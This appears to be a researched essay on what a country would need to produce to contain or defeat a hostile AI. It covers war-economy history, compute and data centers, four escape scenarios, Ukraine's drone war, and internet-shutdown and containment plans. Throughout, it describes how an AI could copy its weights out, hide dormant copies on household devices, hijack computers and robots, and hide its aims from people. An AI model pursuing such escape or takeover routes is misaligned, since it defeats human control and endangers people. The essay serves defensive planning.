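# What a human defensive mobilization against a hostile AI would need to produce

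## What the question asks and what a reader needs to know first

In a defensive mobilization against a hostile AI, a country would use its people, factories and stockpiles to defeat, or at least outlast, an AI system that acts outside human control and against human interests. Nobody has fought such a war, and research on the subject is new. Gruetzemacher (2026) notes in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* that most of the directly relevant work appeared within the previous year. "Hostile" describes what the system does and doesn't imply hatred or consciousness. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) point out in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that a system with a badly specified goal can do great harm without any ill will. They also caution that many of the scenarios assume abilities that no system has yet shown.

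The question is what the defending side's factories, workshops and offices should produce. Output helps only if it hurts this particular enemy or protects people from it, so the number of factories doesn't settle the question. A large industrial country could probably make a great many tanks, aircraft and shells, as past war economies did. A tank might be very useful against a robot factory, but it is useless against a program running on a rented server on another continent.

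### What a war economy can do

The United States in the Second World War is the standard example of industrial mobilization. Its factories built 309 tanks in 1940 and 29,500 in 1943, more than Germany built in the whole war. Aircraft output rose from 5,865 in 1939 to 96,379 in 1944, and war spending rose from under 2 percent of national output to 40 percent. These figures come from *McNair Paper 50, Chapter 9* (1996), the production chapter of Gropman's National Defense University study, *Mobilizing U.S. Industry in World War II*.

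Gropman denies that any of this was a miracle. Total industrial output grew by 25 percent between 1941 and 1945, compared with 53 percent in the peacetime years 1921 to 1925. Most of the weapons came from converting existing factories, and the government paid for new plants where that wasn't enough. American car makers sold an average of 3.3 million cars a year between 1935 and 1941. According to San Jose State University, they sold 139 in 1943, and over the war they built 2.6 million military trucks and more than 49,000 tanks.

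The United States had time for a slow conversion. It set up its first agency to study mobilization in August 1939 and the last of its supervisory bodies in May 1943, while two oceans kept enemy bombers away from its factories. Gropman warns that a later war might not allow such a delay.

A mobilization also has to produce many things less famous than tanks and aircraft. Between July 1940 and July 1945, American industry delivered 296,429 military aircraft, 86,333 tanks and about 327 million artillery and tank rounds. It also delivered nearly 23 million ampoules of penicillin and 5.26 million miles of field wire, which soldiers unroll to connect telephones. Field wire might matter more than tanks to people who could no longer trust a digital network.

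### What an AI is made of

A trained AI model is a file of numbers, called weights or parameters, that training adjusts until the model works well. Anyone with the file and enough suitable chips can run the model. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters. The download is 1.56 terabytes, according to Willison (2026) in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*. It fits on a portable hard drive, and copying it over a one-gigabit-per-second connection takes about three and a half hours and leaves the original in place.

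K3 is an open-weight model, which means that its developer publishes its weights and developers anywhere may download, run and adapt them. By July 2026, people had downloaded Chinese open-weight language models more than 10 billion times, according to Xinhua's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026). Moonshot has since published a successor, K3.1 Pro, which the People's Daily article *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026) describes as the largest open model in the world. The leading American developers keep their weights private, so one of their models could spread only if somebody stole the weights or the model sent them out itself.

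Compute means the chips, and the time on them, needed to train or run a model. The usual unit is the H100-equivalent, the capacity of one Nvidia H100 chip. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so just holding K3's weights at full size takes about twenty of them. Less powerful machines can run a model of that size from ordinary memory or disk, but very slowly.

Moonshot could distribute as many copies of its K3 model's weights as anyone wanted, but it could not copy the chips needed to run them, which have to be made in specialized factories. The company unveiled K3 on July 17, 2026, and stopped taking new subscribers three days later. *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) reports that demand had overwhelmed its computing capacity. A week after that, Moonshot released the weights publicly, and Willison found seven providers already selling access to the model.

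The world's stock of AI chips is large but countable. A January 2026 estimate put it at more than 15 million H100-equivalents, which needed more than 10 gigawatts of electricity, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). Five companies owned 71 percent of the total at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry. By September 2026, the 86 sites that Epoch AI follows held an estimated 44 percent of the world total.

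Most of these chips run in data centers, which are groups of buildings full of computers. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* describes a typical unit, a cabinet a little over two meters tall that holds 72 chips and draws more than 100 kilowatts, as much as a hundred American homes. An ordinary data center cabinet draws about a tenth of that. Air cannot carry away that much heat, so liquid coolant flows through metal plates mounted on the chips. The coolant passes the heat to water, and large chillers or cooling towers outside release it. The electricity comes from the public grid, from gas-fired plants on the site, or from both, with diesel generators as backup.

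The biggest AI data centers use as much power as a city. In late 2026, the largest that Epoch AI knew of was Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, with 1,246 megawatts for its computers alone and the computing capacity of about 1.475 million H100 chips. San Diego, by comparison, draws about 800 megawatts on average. Such figures are estimates, based partly on satellite images of cooling equipment. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) puts about 80 percent of its power estimates within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Sites this large are hard to hide because their chillers have to be outdoors. Sites under 100 megawatts are harder to find, and together they have a lot of computing capacity.

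To affect anything outside its building, an AI also needs network links or people who carry its output out. Distance hardly matters, because it adds little delay. Epoch AI estimates that a signal from Texas reaches Tokyo in about 50 milliseconds, while a model takes about ten seconds to write a thousand words. The machine behind an attack on one country's hospitals could therefore be almost anywhere.

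A hostile AI also needs physical labor to replace pumps, chips and generators when they fail. Humans do most of that work for now, which is one reason Gruetzemacher counts robots and factories, along with data centers, networks and power, among the things an AI at global scale would depend on.

### Four cases

A hostile AI could have these things in very different arrangements, and what its opponents need depends on the arrangement. Four cases, illustrated with invented examples, cover most of the possibilities.

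In the known-site case, the hostile AI runs in a few data centers and the authorities know where they are. For example, a developer's newest model might seize control of the three publicly known buildings where it was trained and lock the operators out of their systems. It would not yet have sent its weights anywhere else.

In the dispersed case, copies of the AI run on many machines in many countries. Suppose an altered version of a downloadable model is running on rented servers and hijacked company computers in forty countries. If police in one country switch off two hundred machines, the remaining copies keep running and find replacement machines.

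The armed case most resembles an ordinary war, since the AI controls robots, weapons or factories. Suppose an army has handed its drone fleet and two drone factories to a single AI system, which then stops obeying orders. The drones now guard the factories and the power station that supplies them.

In the proxy case, the AI acts through people, companies or a state that serve it, knowingly or not. Suppose an AI uses money from online fraud to pay programmers and a lobbying firm, and gives one government intelligence so good that the government protects the AI's data centers. Most of the programmers think they work for an ordinary software company.

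The common suggestion to switch the AI off fits the known-site case fairly well. Sienicki and Sienicki grant that operators can disconnect a model on known infrastructure or shut down its hardware, but they doubt that people will necessarily notice the danger in time, be able to reach the machines, and be able to stop them without causing something worse. The assumption about reach fails in the dispersed case, and also in the proxy case if a government guards the machines. An AI doesn't need a robot body to have physical effects, because it can act through software that operates machinery or through people who act on what it tells them.

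For a dispersed AI, the realistic aim may be containment, which means stopping it from acting and spreading without necessarily destroying every copy. Gruetzemacher describes a hypothetical way a copy might survive even containment. Before its defeat, the AI splits its weights among many household devices and leaves behind a small program that monitors the news. When the news indicates that people are lifting their emergency measures, the program restarts the model. Gruetzemacher concedes that a model running this way would be extremely slow, but the scenario bears on how long defenders might have to keep their networks shut down.

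Real events could combine these cases or move from one to another. An AI in a known building, for example, might also have paid helpers outside it. Gruetzemacher describes a short period just after an escape when a capable system still depends on machines that its opponents can identify. If its files were about the size of K3's, the system could end that period in an afternoon by copying them over a single fast connection, provided that suitable chips were waiting at the other end. Defenders would also have to choose what to do before they knew which case they faced, so equipment useful in several cases has an advantage over equipment ideal for one.

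### What the defenders would need

The needs fall into three groups. The defenders would have to deny the AI its machines and power. They would also have to keep people and their institutions working without digital networks, because the AI might control those networks or the defenders might have shut them down. Finally, they might need soldiers and conventional weapons.

The importance of each group depends on the case. Denial against three known buildings might take an order, a crew of electricians and some guards, and industry would have little to add. Denial against copies in forty countries would take measures so broad that they also harmed the defenders, because hospitals, waterworks and food suppliers use the same grid and cables as the AI. So the harder a country pressed on denial, the more radios, paper forms, hand pumps and trained clerks it would need. Against an armed AI, it would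 need much of what was on the 1943 list, though perhaps in different proportions. A proxy campaign would mainly burden courts, police and anyone who has to decide whether an order is genuine, and little of what they need is made in factories.

The evidence on this is indirect. Some of it comes from arguments, planning studies, and exercises in which people act out an invented crisis. Some comes from events with other causes, such as war damage to data centers, industrial accidents, nuclear tests that sent electromagnetic pulses through electrical equipment, long blackouts, and cyberattacks that forced offices back to paper. Other sources include radio practice in the field by amateurs and relief workers, archived government plans for ruling a country after an attack, and procurement data on how long a transformer takes to arrive. A few results are mathematically proven, such as that no amount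 of computing can break a correctly used one-time pad, which is a secret random key as long as the message.

None of these involved a hostile AI. Unlike a storm, a hostile AI could search for the backup generator, and unlike the human enemies in past wars, it could copy itself. Sienicki and Sienicki insist that evidence for one step in a chain of events does not automatically support the whole chain, and the same caution applies to evidence about defense. A hospital that used paper records for three weeks after a cyberattack has shown only that its staff could do so while the telephones, suppliers and neighboring hospitals still functioned.

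## Whether tanks, aircraft and shells would matter: the arguments

The case for or against using conventional weapons on a hostile AI rests on argument. Some writers think an able AI would win without giving an army a target. Others point out that every AI runs in a building that soldiers can seize, on electricity that people have to keep supplying. Most of these writers were asking whether AI could defeat or kill everyone, but their premises also bear on what a country should manufacture.

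### The case that firepower would be beside the point

Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run the grantmaking foundation Open Philanthropy, published an early version of the case in 2022 in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, an essay on his blog Cold Takes. He supposes an AI that can do whatever a person working remotely at a computer can do, which need not be superintelligent, and estimates how many copies of it there could be.

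Karnofsky assumes that training the AI takes 10³⁰ arithmetic operations and that one running copy uses 10¹⁴ operations a second. The operations used in training would therefore be enough to run one copy for 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 300 million years. So whoever had the computing power to train the AI could run several hundred million copies for about a year each, more than a hundred times the active and reserve strength of the American armed forces. His figure for running a copy is low, a tenth of the central estimate in the forecasting report he used. With the central estimate, the copies would number in the tens of millions, which is still more than any army.

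Turned into an argument about weapons, and with some help from later writers, the reasoning goes like this:

1. An AI with human-level skills could run in enormous numbers and act wherever a network reaches.
2. It could beat people by breaking into their computer systems, spreading engineered diseases, persuading or threatening the people in charge, or paying for help. None of these methods puts an army in the field.
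3. It would stay hidden, or behind human protectors, until it no longer had to fear attack.
4. Tanks, aircraft and shells work only on things that their users can find, reach and afford to destroy.
5. So tanks, aircraft and shells would hardly affect the outcome.

The second premise has some support. Experts at a January workshop thought that even short spells of autonomous operation might speed up cyberattacks and make sophisticated ones cheaper, according to the Federation of American Scientists (2026). *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives a real example of an AI raising money. A language model posting on X as Truth Terminal posted a request for funds to rent a server. Donations from its audience left it with more than $50 million in cryptocurrency, according to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If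 Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025). That is more than enough to hire a few hundred people, though far too little to buy a government.

Yudkowsky and Soares don't claim to know which method an AI would choose. They compare the AI to the chess program Stockfish. People can predict that Stockfish will beat a human player without being able to predict its moves.

The journalist Timothy B. Lee disputes the comparison with chess in Understanding AI's *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing*. Chess players start with equal forces and see the whole board, so a small difference in skill can decide the game. Lee argues that a rogue AI would start with a huge material disadvantage against governments and large companies, and that in a real war it would have to learn by trial and error what worked. He cites the Second World War, in which Enrico Fermi and Alan Turing helped the Allies win,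 while Roosevelt and Churchill, who controlled the resources, kept the power. People could also ask other AI systems for advice, and Lee expects rival laboratories to match any leading model within months.

That last reply assumes the advisers are loyal. Karnofsky instead imagines AI systems around the world cooperating with one another, including those that people were relying on for help. He grants that nobody knows whether separately built systems would share goals. The point about material disadvantage is stronger. An AI that starts out weak has to survive until it is strong, so the whole argument depends on the third premise.

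Karnofsky concedes that if everyone could see that the AIs were trying to take over, people could attack or shut down the few areas that hold most of the servers. The AIs would therefore need what he calls a headquarters, property where they could safely run servers and build machines. Human allies might buy it for them, or a government might shelter it. The AIs might also pretend to do ordinary work on a company's own servers. In time the headquarters could become dangerous enough that people would hesitate to attack it, as they hesitate to attack many small countries now.

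His own numbers allow a rough estimate of how many copies such a place could run. An H100 chip performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, enough for ten of his copies. With the same computing power per megawatt as Colossus 2, the giant Memphis data center, a ten-megawatt site would equal nearly 12,000 H100s and run some 118,000 copies. That is as many workers as a very large technology company has, in a site small enough to be hard to find. But all the world's AI chips in January 2026, running at full capacity, would have supported only about 150 million copies. Unless the software became far more efficient, the population that outnumbers armies would have to run mostly in data centers that people can find.

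A hostile AI could also run on hijacked computers. In *Import AI 467*, Clark describes a prototype from researchers in Toronto, Cambridge and elsewhere that breaks into computers and uses their graphics chips to run the model that plans the next break-in. Artillery could not stop this. But few hijacked computers have nearly enough memory for a model like Kimi K3, so the copies that spread most easily would probably be the less capable ones.

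### The case that an AI stands on ground soldiers can hold

The best-known study on the other side is *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025), published by RAND, an American research institute with a long history in nuclear strategy. Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon started from the hypothesis that there was no scenario in which AI would conclusively threaten human extinction, then looked for one. Michael Vermeer, the lead author, explains the results in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* in Scientific American.

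The team expected some people to survive even if an AI launched all of the world's 12,000 or so nuclear warheads. Disease was a more plausible cause of extinction. A pathogen that killed 99.99 percent of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, but a combination of pathogens might come close to killing everyone if the AI could also reach the communities that had isolated themselves. The third threat was gases that trap far more heat than carbon dioxide does. A few hundred megatons of them could make the whole planet uninhabitable, but the AI would have to produce them without anyone noticing in time.

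Vermeer and his colleagues concluded that to do any of this, an AI would need to have extinction as its objective, control the relevant physical systems, win people's help while hiding its purpose, and keep operating without human maintainers. The last requirement matters most to whether weapons would be useful. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes the team's judgment that once a pandemic had killed enough people, the infrastructure AI now runs on "would almost certainly shut down."

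Vermeer and his colleagues were not recommending tanks. Still, a general could build an argument on their finding:

1. An AI runs on chips that need buildings, power, cooling and spare parts.
2. People still do most of the work of supplying and repairing these things.
3. The buildings, plants, mines and workers are on territory that soldiers can seize, guard or cut off.
4. So an army that controlled the territory could decide whether the AI went on running.

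The first premise is beyond dispute, and the second is true for now. Ajeya Cotra, of the AI evaluation group METR, guesses that tens of millions of people are needed to sustain the current population of AIs. Lee disagrees with Cotra about most of the future but agrees about that. In their debate in *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, Lee stresses how scattered the work is. If an essential material comes from a mine in Chile, somebody has to be at that mine. Other people climb poles or squeeze through crawl spaces to connect fiber. Lee also suspects that if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished but left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might take decades to restart the factories.

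How long this dependence will last is much less certain. Cotra defines a self-sufficient AI population as one that could keep copying itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died. It would have to run the power plants, mine quartz, make chips and repair the robots that did all this. She thinks such a population could exist within five years and more likely than not will within ten. Lee puts the chance of one within twenty years at under 10 percent, with a median estimate of fifty years. Much of their disagreement is about robots. Cotra thinks today's humanoid robots mainly lack good enough minds, which AI progress would supply. Lee thinks they also lack hands as good as human ones and bodies that work for years without expensive repairs.

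Others expect physical work to follow quickly once AI can do the thinking. AI Frontiers' *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* uses US government tables of what each industry buys from the others to estimate that a fully automated economy could double its physical output roughly every year. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* predicts that AI will first direct human workers, because that requires no new machines. An AI at that stage would still depend on people.

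The general's argument has a weakness in the phase of directed labor. An AI that depends on people has a reason to keep them alive and working, and it could win without killing many of them. In May 1940 German bombers killed about a thousand people in Rotterdam, and the Netherlands, a country of some nine million, surrendered. Power station crews under an AI's control might keep turning up for work because they were afraid or well paid, or because their families needed the electricity. Cotra notes that the number of people needed matters a great deal. Once an AI needs only a few thousand, a small group of coerced workers or willing defectors could be enough.

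This argument therefore depends mainly on its third premise. The defenders must be able to reach the territory and be willing to lose whatever else is on it. Both arguments thus depend on where the AI is and who else is there. An army can occupy one hostile data center, but it can't occupy the suppliers of every chip and power plant in the world, and it would gain little by cutting off a grid that also powers its own hospitals.

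### What each kind of force could do

If the AI were running at known sites, infantry could surround the buildings, protect the electricians and technicians who shut them down, and stop anyone from turning them on again. Many sites would be easy to isolate, since 67 percent of new American facilities are planned for rural areas, according to the Modern War Institute. Shells and missiles would be a last resort if nobody could get inside. Help Net Security's *AI sovereignty makes data centers strategic targets for cyber operations* cites Iran's attack on two Amazon data centers in March 2026 as proof that cheap drones can reach such buildings. But investigators couldn't learn from a bombed building whether the AI's weights had been copied elsewhere before the strike.

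The skeptics about firepower are right if the AI is dispersed. Tanks would be no use then, because the machines it runs on belong to companies and households, most of them in countries with which the defenders are at peace. Soldiers could help police to search buildings and guard the few sites large enough to run a very capable copy.

One argument that conventional weapons would matter is that a hostile AI could take control of robots people already own, which may be its most worrying supply of machines. A RAND paper on robotics warns that millions of robots might someday be "a software update away from embodying AI-enabled adversaries." The defenders would then need to shoot down drones, retake factories and cut their supplies, using most of what an ordinary army has. This argument holds only while people still have an army of their own. In a later post for Planned Obsolescence, Cotra describes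 a world in which every country relies on a fully automated military, and thinks AI systems there could trivially take over if they wanted to.

If the AI acts through proxies, the value of conventional forces depends on who those proxies are. Against a company or a fraud ring, soldiers would add little to what the police can do. If a state protects the AI, the defenders face that state's army, and possibly its nuclear weapons. Conventional forces would then matter as much as they do in any war between states, above all as a deterrent.

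| Force | Known-site case | Dispersed case | Armed case | Proxy case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tanks and other armor | Get crews past barricades or armed guards | No use | Retake ground, at high risk from drones | Fight or deter the army of a state that protects the AI |
| Artillery | Last resort if nobody can get inside | No use | Hit robots, drone launchers and factories within range | Useful only in a war with that state |
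| Aircraft | Bring troops and technicians to remote sites | Transport only | Find and strike distant targets, if the AI doesn't control the air defenses | Useful mainly in a war with that state |
| Air defense | Little use unless the AI gets drones | Little use | Essential for cities, power plants and troops | Protects the home country in a war with that state |
| Long-range missiles | Last resort against a site abroad, at the risk of war | No use, with too many small sites | Hit factories far behind the front | Deter, but their use could widen the war |
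| Infantry | Most useful: takes the site intact and guards it | Helps police search and guard buildings | Holds recaptured ground and factories | Guards public buildings and utilities |

Infantry has some use in every case. Air defense is the hardest item to plan for because it is nearly useless in two cases and indispensable in the armed case.

### Cheap machines in large numbers: Ukraine

The drone war in Ukraine is the nearest thing so far to the armed case, although people still fly most of the drones. Ukraine's defense ministry planned to buy about 4.5 million first-person-view drones in 2025. A pilot steers these small aircraft into a target by watching video from an onboard camera. Analysts at the Royal United Services Institute, a British defense think tank, estimated in early 2025 that small drones accounted for 60 to 70 percent of damaged and destroyed Russian equipment. They also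 found that 60 to 80 percent of Ukraine's first-person-view drones never reached their targets, and that drones worked best in combination with artillery.

Price is the central problem in defending against long-range drones. By common estimates, one of Russia's Shahed-type attack drones costs $20,000 to $50,000, while a Patriot interceptor missile costs around $4 million. On the night of September 6, 2025, Russia launched about 810 attack drones and decoys, together with 13 missiles. Ukraine's air force reported stopping 747 of the drones and four of the missiles. Ukraine could not have fired a Patriot at each drone, so it relies instead on jamming, machine guns mounted on pickup trucks, older anti-aircraft guns, and increasingly on interceptor drones, which cost a few thousand dollars each and hit the attacking drone or explode beside it. In July 2025, President Volodymyr Zelensky set a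 production target of 1,000 interceptor drones a day.

Closer to the front, each side has spent years trying to jam the radio link between the other's pilots and their drones. Russia responded with drones controlled through fiber-optic cable, and Ukraine soon copied them. Each drone unwinds a hair-thin glass cable behind it, often 10 to 20 kilometers long, which carries the video and steering commands, so jammers can't block them. The spool makes the drone heavier and the cable can snag, but the main defenses left are guns and nets, and both armies now hang nets over their supply roads.

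Microwave weapons could disable many drones at once by overloading their electronics. At a demonstration in Indiana in August 2025, Leonidas, a system from the American company Epirus, brought down 49 drones with a single pulse. Those drones had no special protection, and neither army in Ukraine has come to depend on such weapons.

An AI that flew its own drones wouldn't need pilots, who take weeks to train. Jamming would also be less effective, because a drone that steers itself by camera has no pilot's link to jam. Jammers could still interfere with satellite navigation and with messages between drones. Nets, guns, interceptors and microwaves act on the aircraft itself, so they would matter about as much as before. A country preparing for the armed case would want very large numbers of them, which its factories would need time to make. It would also want to strike the factories making the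 AI's drones, and there is still no cheap replacement for long-range missiles and aircraft in that role.

### Weapons that need software and weapons that don't

All of this assumes that the defenders would keep control of their weapons. In 2018 the US Government Accountability Office reported that testers had found critical security weaknesses in nearly all the major weapon systems they examined during development. In one case, two testers got into a system in an hour and took full control of it in a day, and a hostile AI might be at least as fast.

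A hostile AI might not need to break into weapons to disable them, because many fail when they lose a signal. Excalibur, an American artillery shell that steers by satellite navigation, hit its targets about 70 percent of the time when Ukraine first used it. Six weeks later, Russia was jamming the signal and the rate had fallen to 6 percent, according to testimony to Congress by the defense analyst Daniel Patt. On July 24, 2025, a software failure, not an attack, interrupted the satellite internet service Starlink for about two and a half hours, and Ukrainian units lost contact along the front.

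Headquarters depend on computing too. In the 2026 war between the United States and Iran, AI systems turned satellite images, drone video and intercepted messages into recommended targets within minutes, according to Dawn's *From battlefields to data centres*. In Ma's *Data centers could help determine who wins the next war* (2026), David Deptula, a retired US Air Force general, says a wartime shortage of compute would be "catastrophic." A government that shut down its data centers to deny them to a hostile AI would cause that shortage for its own forces.

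Removing the software also makes weapons slower. Ben Zweibelson, a military theorist, describes in *Whale Songs of Wars Not Yet Waged* (2023) how people are moving from being "in the loop," where a machine waits for their approval, to "on the loop," where it acts unless they intervene. Small Wars Journal's *Humanity's Last Order* (2026) goes further and predicts that any military that insists on either arrangement will lose. That prediction is about wars between human states. In a war against a hostile AI, commanders of a fast, fully automated army would have to trust that the enemy could not take it over. Slower weapons that need a human operator may therefore be safer.

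Many existing weapons can be used without computers. Rifles, mortars and machine guns contain no software. A crew can aim an old towed howitzer with an optical sight and a printed firing table, and receive orders over a field telephone. The Soviet ZU-23-2, a twin-barreled anti-aircraft gun from around 1960, lets a gunner aim by eye, and Ukrainian crews still use it against drones. The T-55 tank, from the 1950s, needs no network. In 2024, Ukrainians shot down reconnaissance drones from the back seat of a Yak-52, a propeller-driven training plane.

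Other weapons contain electronics but need no link to the outside once fired. Early versions of the American TOW anti-tank missile receive steering commands through a wire, and a ballistic missile with inertial guidance works out its position from its own movement. An enemy could still tamper with their parts or test equipment beforehand, but jamming or cutting a network would not stop them. Modern fighters, long-range air defense batteries and most military drones are much harder to separate from their computers and data links, and they make up much of what the armed case calls for.

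Simple weapons are less accurate, so they need more ammunition. A howitzer may need dozens of unguided shells to do what one guided shell could. The factory that makes the unguided shells probably uses computer-controlled machine tools. The trucks that carry them to the front need fuel, and fuel suppliers use digital networks for orders and payments.

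## What planning studies and simulated crises say a response would need

Measures broad enough to stop a dispersed AI would also harm its opponents, including fuel suppliers. A few researchers have tried to work out which measures would be worth that harm, and RAND has run officials and analysts through a simulated crisis to see what they would ask for. These studies and exercises are good for finding gaps in a plan, but they can't show that a measure would work.

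### Deciding what to shut off

Gruetzemacher ranks the five things an AI depends on roughly by how much shutting each one down would harm people, from least to most: data centers, networks, robots, factories and electricity. An AI might last in one region with only some of them.

His response plan applies only while people could still regain control, however great the losses. If they couldn't, a response would be useless and only prevention would be worthwhile. He also separates accidents, such as automated systems reacting to one another too fast for anyone to follow, from incidents in which an AI works against the people trying to stop it. Both have three classes of containment.

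| Class | Against a hostile AI | Against an accident |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Closer monitoring, isolating particular systems, using a defensive AI; nothing larger than one data center | Kill switches inside a company, limits on how fast an AI may act, points where a person must approve |
| 1 | Closing groups of data centers, cutting networks, disabling robots | Emergency shutdowns by regulators, splitting up the national network |
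| 2 | Shutting down power and production over wide areas | Simultaneous shutdowns in several countries |

For accidents, Gruetzemacher recommends that operators install circuit breakers in advance. These trip automatically and reset quickly. American stock exchanges halt trading this way when prices fall steeply, and nuclear reactors shut down automatically when readings pass a safety limit. If a breaker fails, it should leave the system disconnected.

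Gruetzemacher prefers to respond to a hostile AI with a ladder of deliberate steps, an idea he takes from Cold War nuclear strategy. Officials would order each step and keep it in force until they had verified that the threat was gone. He mostly rules out automatic triggers for Class 2 because a false alarm would itself be a catastrophe, but he allows for one with an extreme threshold in case the AI has left people unable to act.

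There may be few incidents between Class 0 and Class 1. Gruetzemacher expects that an incident extending beyond one data center would usually involve copies of the AI in many places, so authorities would seldom need to close just two or three. A country that had prepared to close only one would be badly short of crews and plans for the larger incident.

His rule for choosing a class is that the harm people expect from the AI should exceed the harm the containment would do. The rule is sensible but leaves out the chance that the measure fails. If a measure would do harm *C* and has a probability *q* of preventing harm *L* from the AI, it is worth taking only if *q* × *L* is greater than *C*. For example, if shutting down the internet for a week had a one-in-five chance of stopping the AI, it would be worth doing only if the AI would otherwise do more than five times as much harm as the shutdown.

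In an emergency, nobody would know any of these numbers well. For Class 2, Gruetzemacher asks for extremely high confidence that the threat is real, but he concedes in a footnote that reaching it may take time.

The harm from containment also grows with time, because the measures must stay in place until defenders remove the threat. Gruetzemacher treats removal as a separate step and warns that lifting the measures before then would restart the crisis. He suggests restarting computers in a special safe mode for inspection. If the authorities had cut the power but not the networks, they could disconnect the networks before turning the power back on.

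The surest method would be to replace all the network and computing equipment. He doubts that anyone would do this unless the damage had come close to threatening humanity's survival. Even a partial replacement would require a great many routers and servers that the AI had never accessed.

This makes preparation more valuable. Gruetzemacher divides preparation into two forms of resilience. The first aims to keep an AI from becoming unstoppable. For instance, robots could require regular cryptographic permission from a human-controlled site, with the check built into their hardware. Power plants could have physical shutdown controls that no computer can override, and restarting them could require two people to be physically present.

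The other form of resilience keeps people alive through the shutdown itself, with food, medicines and backup power. This lowers *C* in the rule, so leaders could justify acting sooner and against smaller threats. He thinks food is the easiest place to start because researchers have already studied how to feed people after a catastrophe. He says no state has acted on their findings, however.

Governments may be reluctant to pay for defenses against an enemy that doesn't exist yet, but *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) gives them another reason to prepare. Jackson expects damaging but ordinary AI accidents to become common, and argues that a country able to absorb them could overtake rivals that got advanced AI first. His models include civil defense and the counterterrorism preparations after September 11, 2001. Manual controls and food reserves would help a country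 through such accidents as well as through a war with an AI.

### Shutting down the internet

If an AI had spread to many countries, the networks would be an obvious target. In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) examines what the United States could do alone, at short notice and worldwide. He also considers nuclear electromagnetic pulse, which he thinks may not be viable. Agreement among these studies is not independent confirmation, because Vermeer also led the RAND study of extinction risk and worked on RAND's crisis exercise, and Gruetzemacher peer-reviewed the internet paper.

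Vermeer examines three ways to shut down the internet, starting with routing. The internet consists of separately managed networks, about 200,000 by his count, which announce the addresses they can reach to neighboring networks. If the largest carriers all withdrew these announcements at once, most of the internet would become unreachable. But the United States would have to control nearly all of those carriers at the same time. Most of them are probably based in other countries, and nobody publishes an official list of them. Automatic monitoring would also detect such a large disturbance and might restore the old routes.

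A shutdown of the domain name system, which translates domain names into the numerical addresses that computers use, looks more practical. The system's top level consists of 13 root servers, which run on nearly 2,000 machines around the world. Twelve organizations operate them, nine with headquarters in the United States and the others in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan. But many other servers keep local copies of the information, so Vermeer estimates that most lookups would fail only after about a day, and network administrators with their own copies could keep some services going.

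The third way is to unplug cables. Networks meet in buildings called exchange points, more than 1,000 of which connect at least two networks. More than 600 undersea cables are also active or planned. Vermeer estimates that disconnecting the exchange points would take thousands of people at hundreds of sites and near-unanimous agreement among governments. Satellites, links within countries and the private cables of large internet companies would still carry traffic. He considers a physical shutdown infeasible unless the owners first rebuild the infrastructure so they can disconnect it quickly.

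A capable AI might also find ways to communicate that don't depend on the systems people had shut off.

A partial shutdown could still be useful. If congestion slowed a one-gigabit connection to ten megabits per second, copying the weights of Moonshot's K3 model would take two weeks instead of an afternoon. That might be long enough to find the machine receiving them. The slowdown would do much less against copies already in place, because sending them short instructions takes hardly any capacity.

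Meanwhile the defenders would lose the network they use for payments, traffic control, emergency services, industrial equipment and parts of the military, and would have to organize the AI's removal without that network. Vermeer concludes that quick action by one country is unlikely to be enough, and that governments should agree beforehand on local, regional and national measures. Such measures are more modest than a global shutdown, but people could rehearse them, and an error would do less damage.

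### Using AI against AI

Vermeer thinks defensive AI has a somewhat better chance, though he calls the idea highly speculative. He describes two kinds. "Digital vermin," a term he credits to his colleague Edward Geist, would copy themselves onto the computers running the hostile AI and use up the computing time it needs. A "hunter/killer" AI would track down the hostile system and delete it.

The vermin and the hunter would both need great skill at breaking into computers, and the vermin would have to adapt faster than the hostile AI could remove them. The hunter may need as much independence as the hostile AI to win, but people would have to be able to control it afterward. Vermeer suspects that no system could meet both requirements. Gruetzemacher would save such tools for removing an AI after it has been contained, because they can't cut off its power or networks right away.

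The defenders' main advantage would be computing power. An escaped AI might have to rely on whatever time it could get on hijacked machines, while the defenders could have whole data centers to themselves. If the five companies that own most of the world's AI chips sided with the defenders and their machines were not compromised, the defenders would have vastly more computing power than the AI. A government that shut down every data center would lose this advantage.

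Cutting the networks would cause a similar problem, because a defensive AI could no longer reach distant copies of the hostile AI it was hunting. Vermeer suggests releasing the defensive AI first and then shutting down parts of the internet, but the delay would give the hostile AI more time to spread.

Instead of giving up AI completely, defenders could keep a few data centers off every public network and use them to run a model they had tested and stored before the crisis. The model couldn't pursue the hostile AI across networks, but it could examine captured copies of it and write fixes for people to apply by hand. Hodgson, Horton and Malone (2025), in *Facing the Artificial Intelligence–Cyber Nexus*, likewise recommend bringing AI into cyber defense while making critical infrastructure more resilient.

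### Finding the AI and protecting what it might attack

Any measure aimed at particular machines requires knowing which machines to target. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) puts this first in its list of what an emergency shutdown would need. All three authors work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky founded and Soares leads. They suggest tracing network addresses and using tools that recognize AI-written text, but warn that finding the system could be "effectively impossible" if it had spread widely.

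Their second item is slowing the AI's spread. Cloud companies, online banks and job sites would check that customers were real people, security teams would look for weaknesses before an attacker did, and publicity campaigns would ask the public not to help the AI. They also want circuit breakers for stock markets, power grids and supply chains. For an AI that had already spread across personal computers, they suggest only topics for research, such as shutting down parts of the grid, and don't know whether any of these measures would work.

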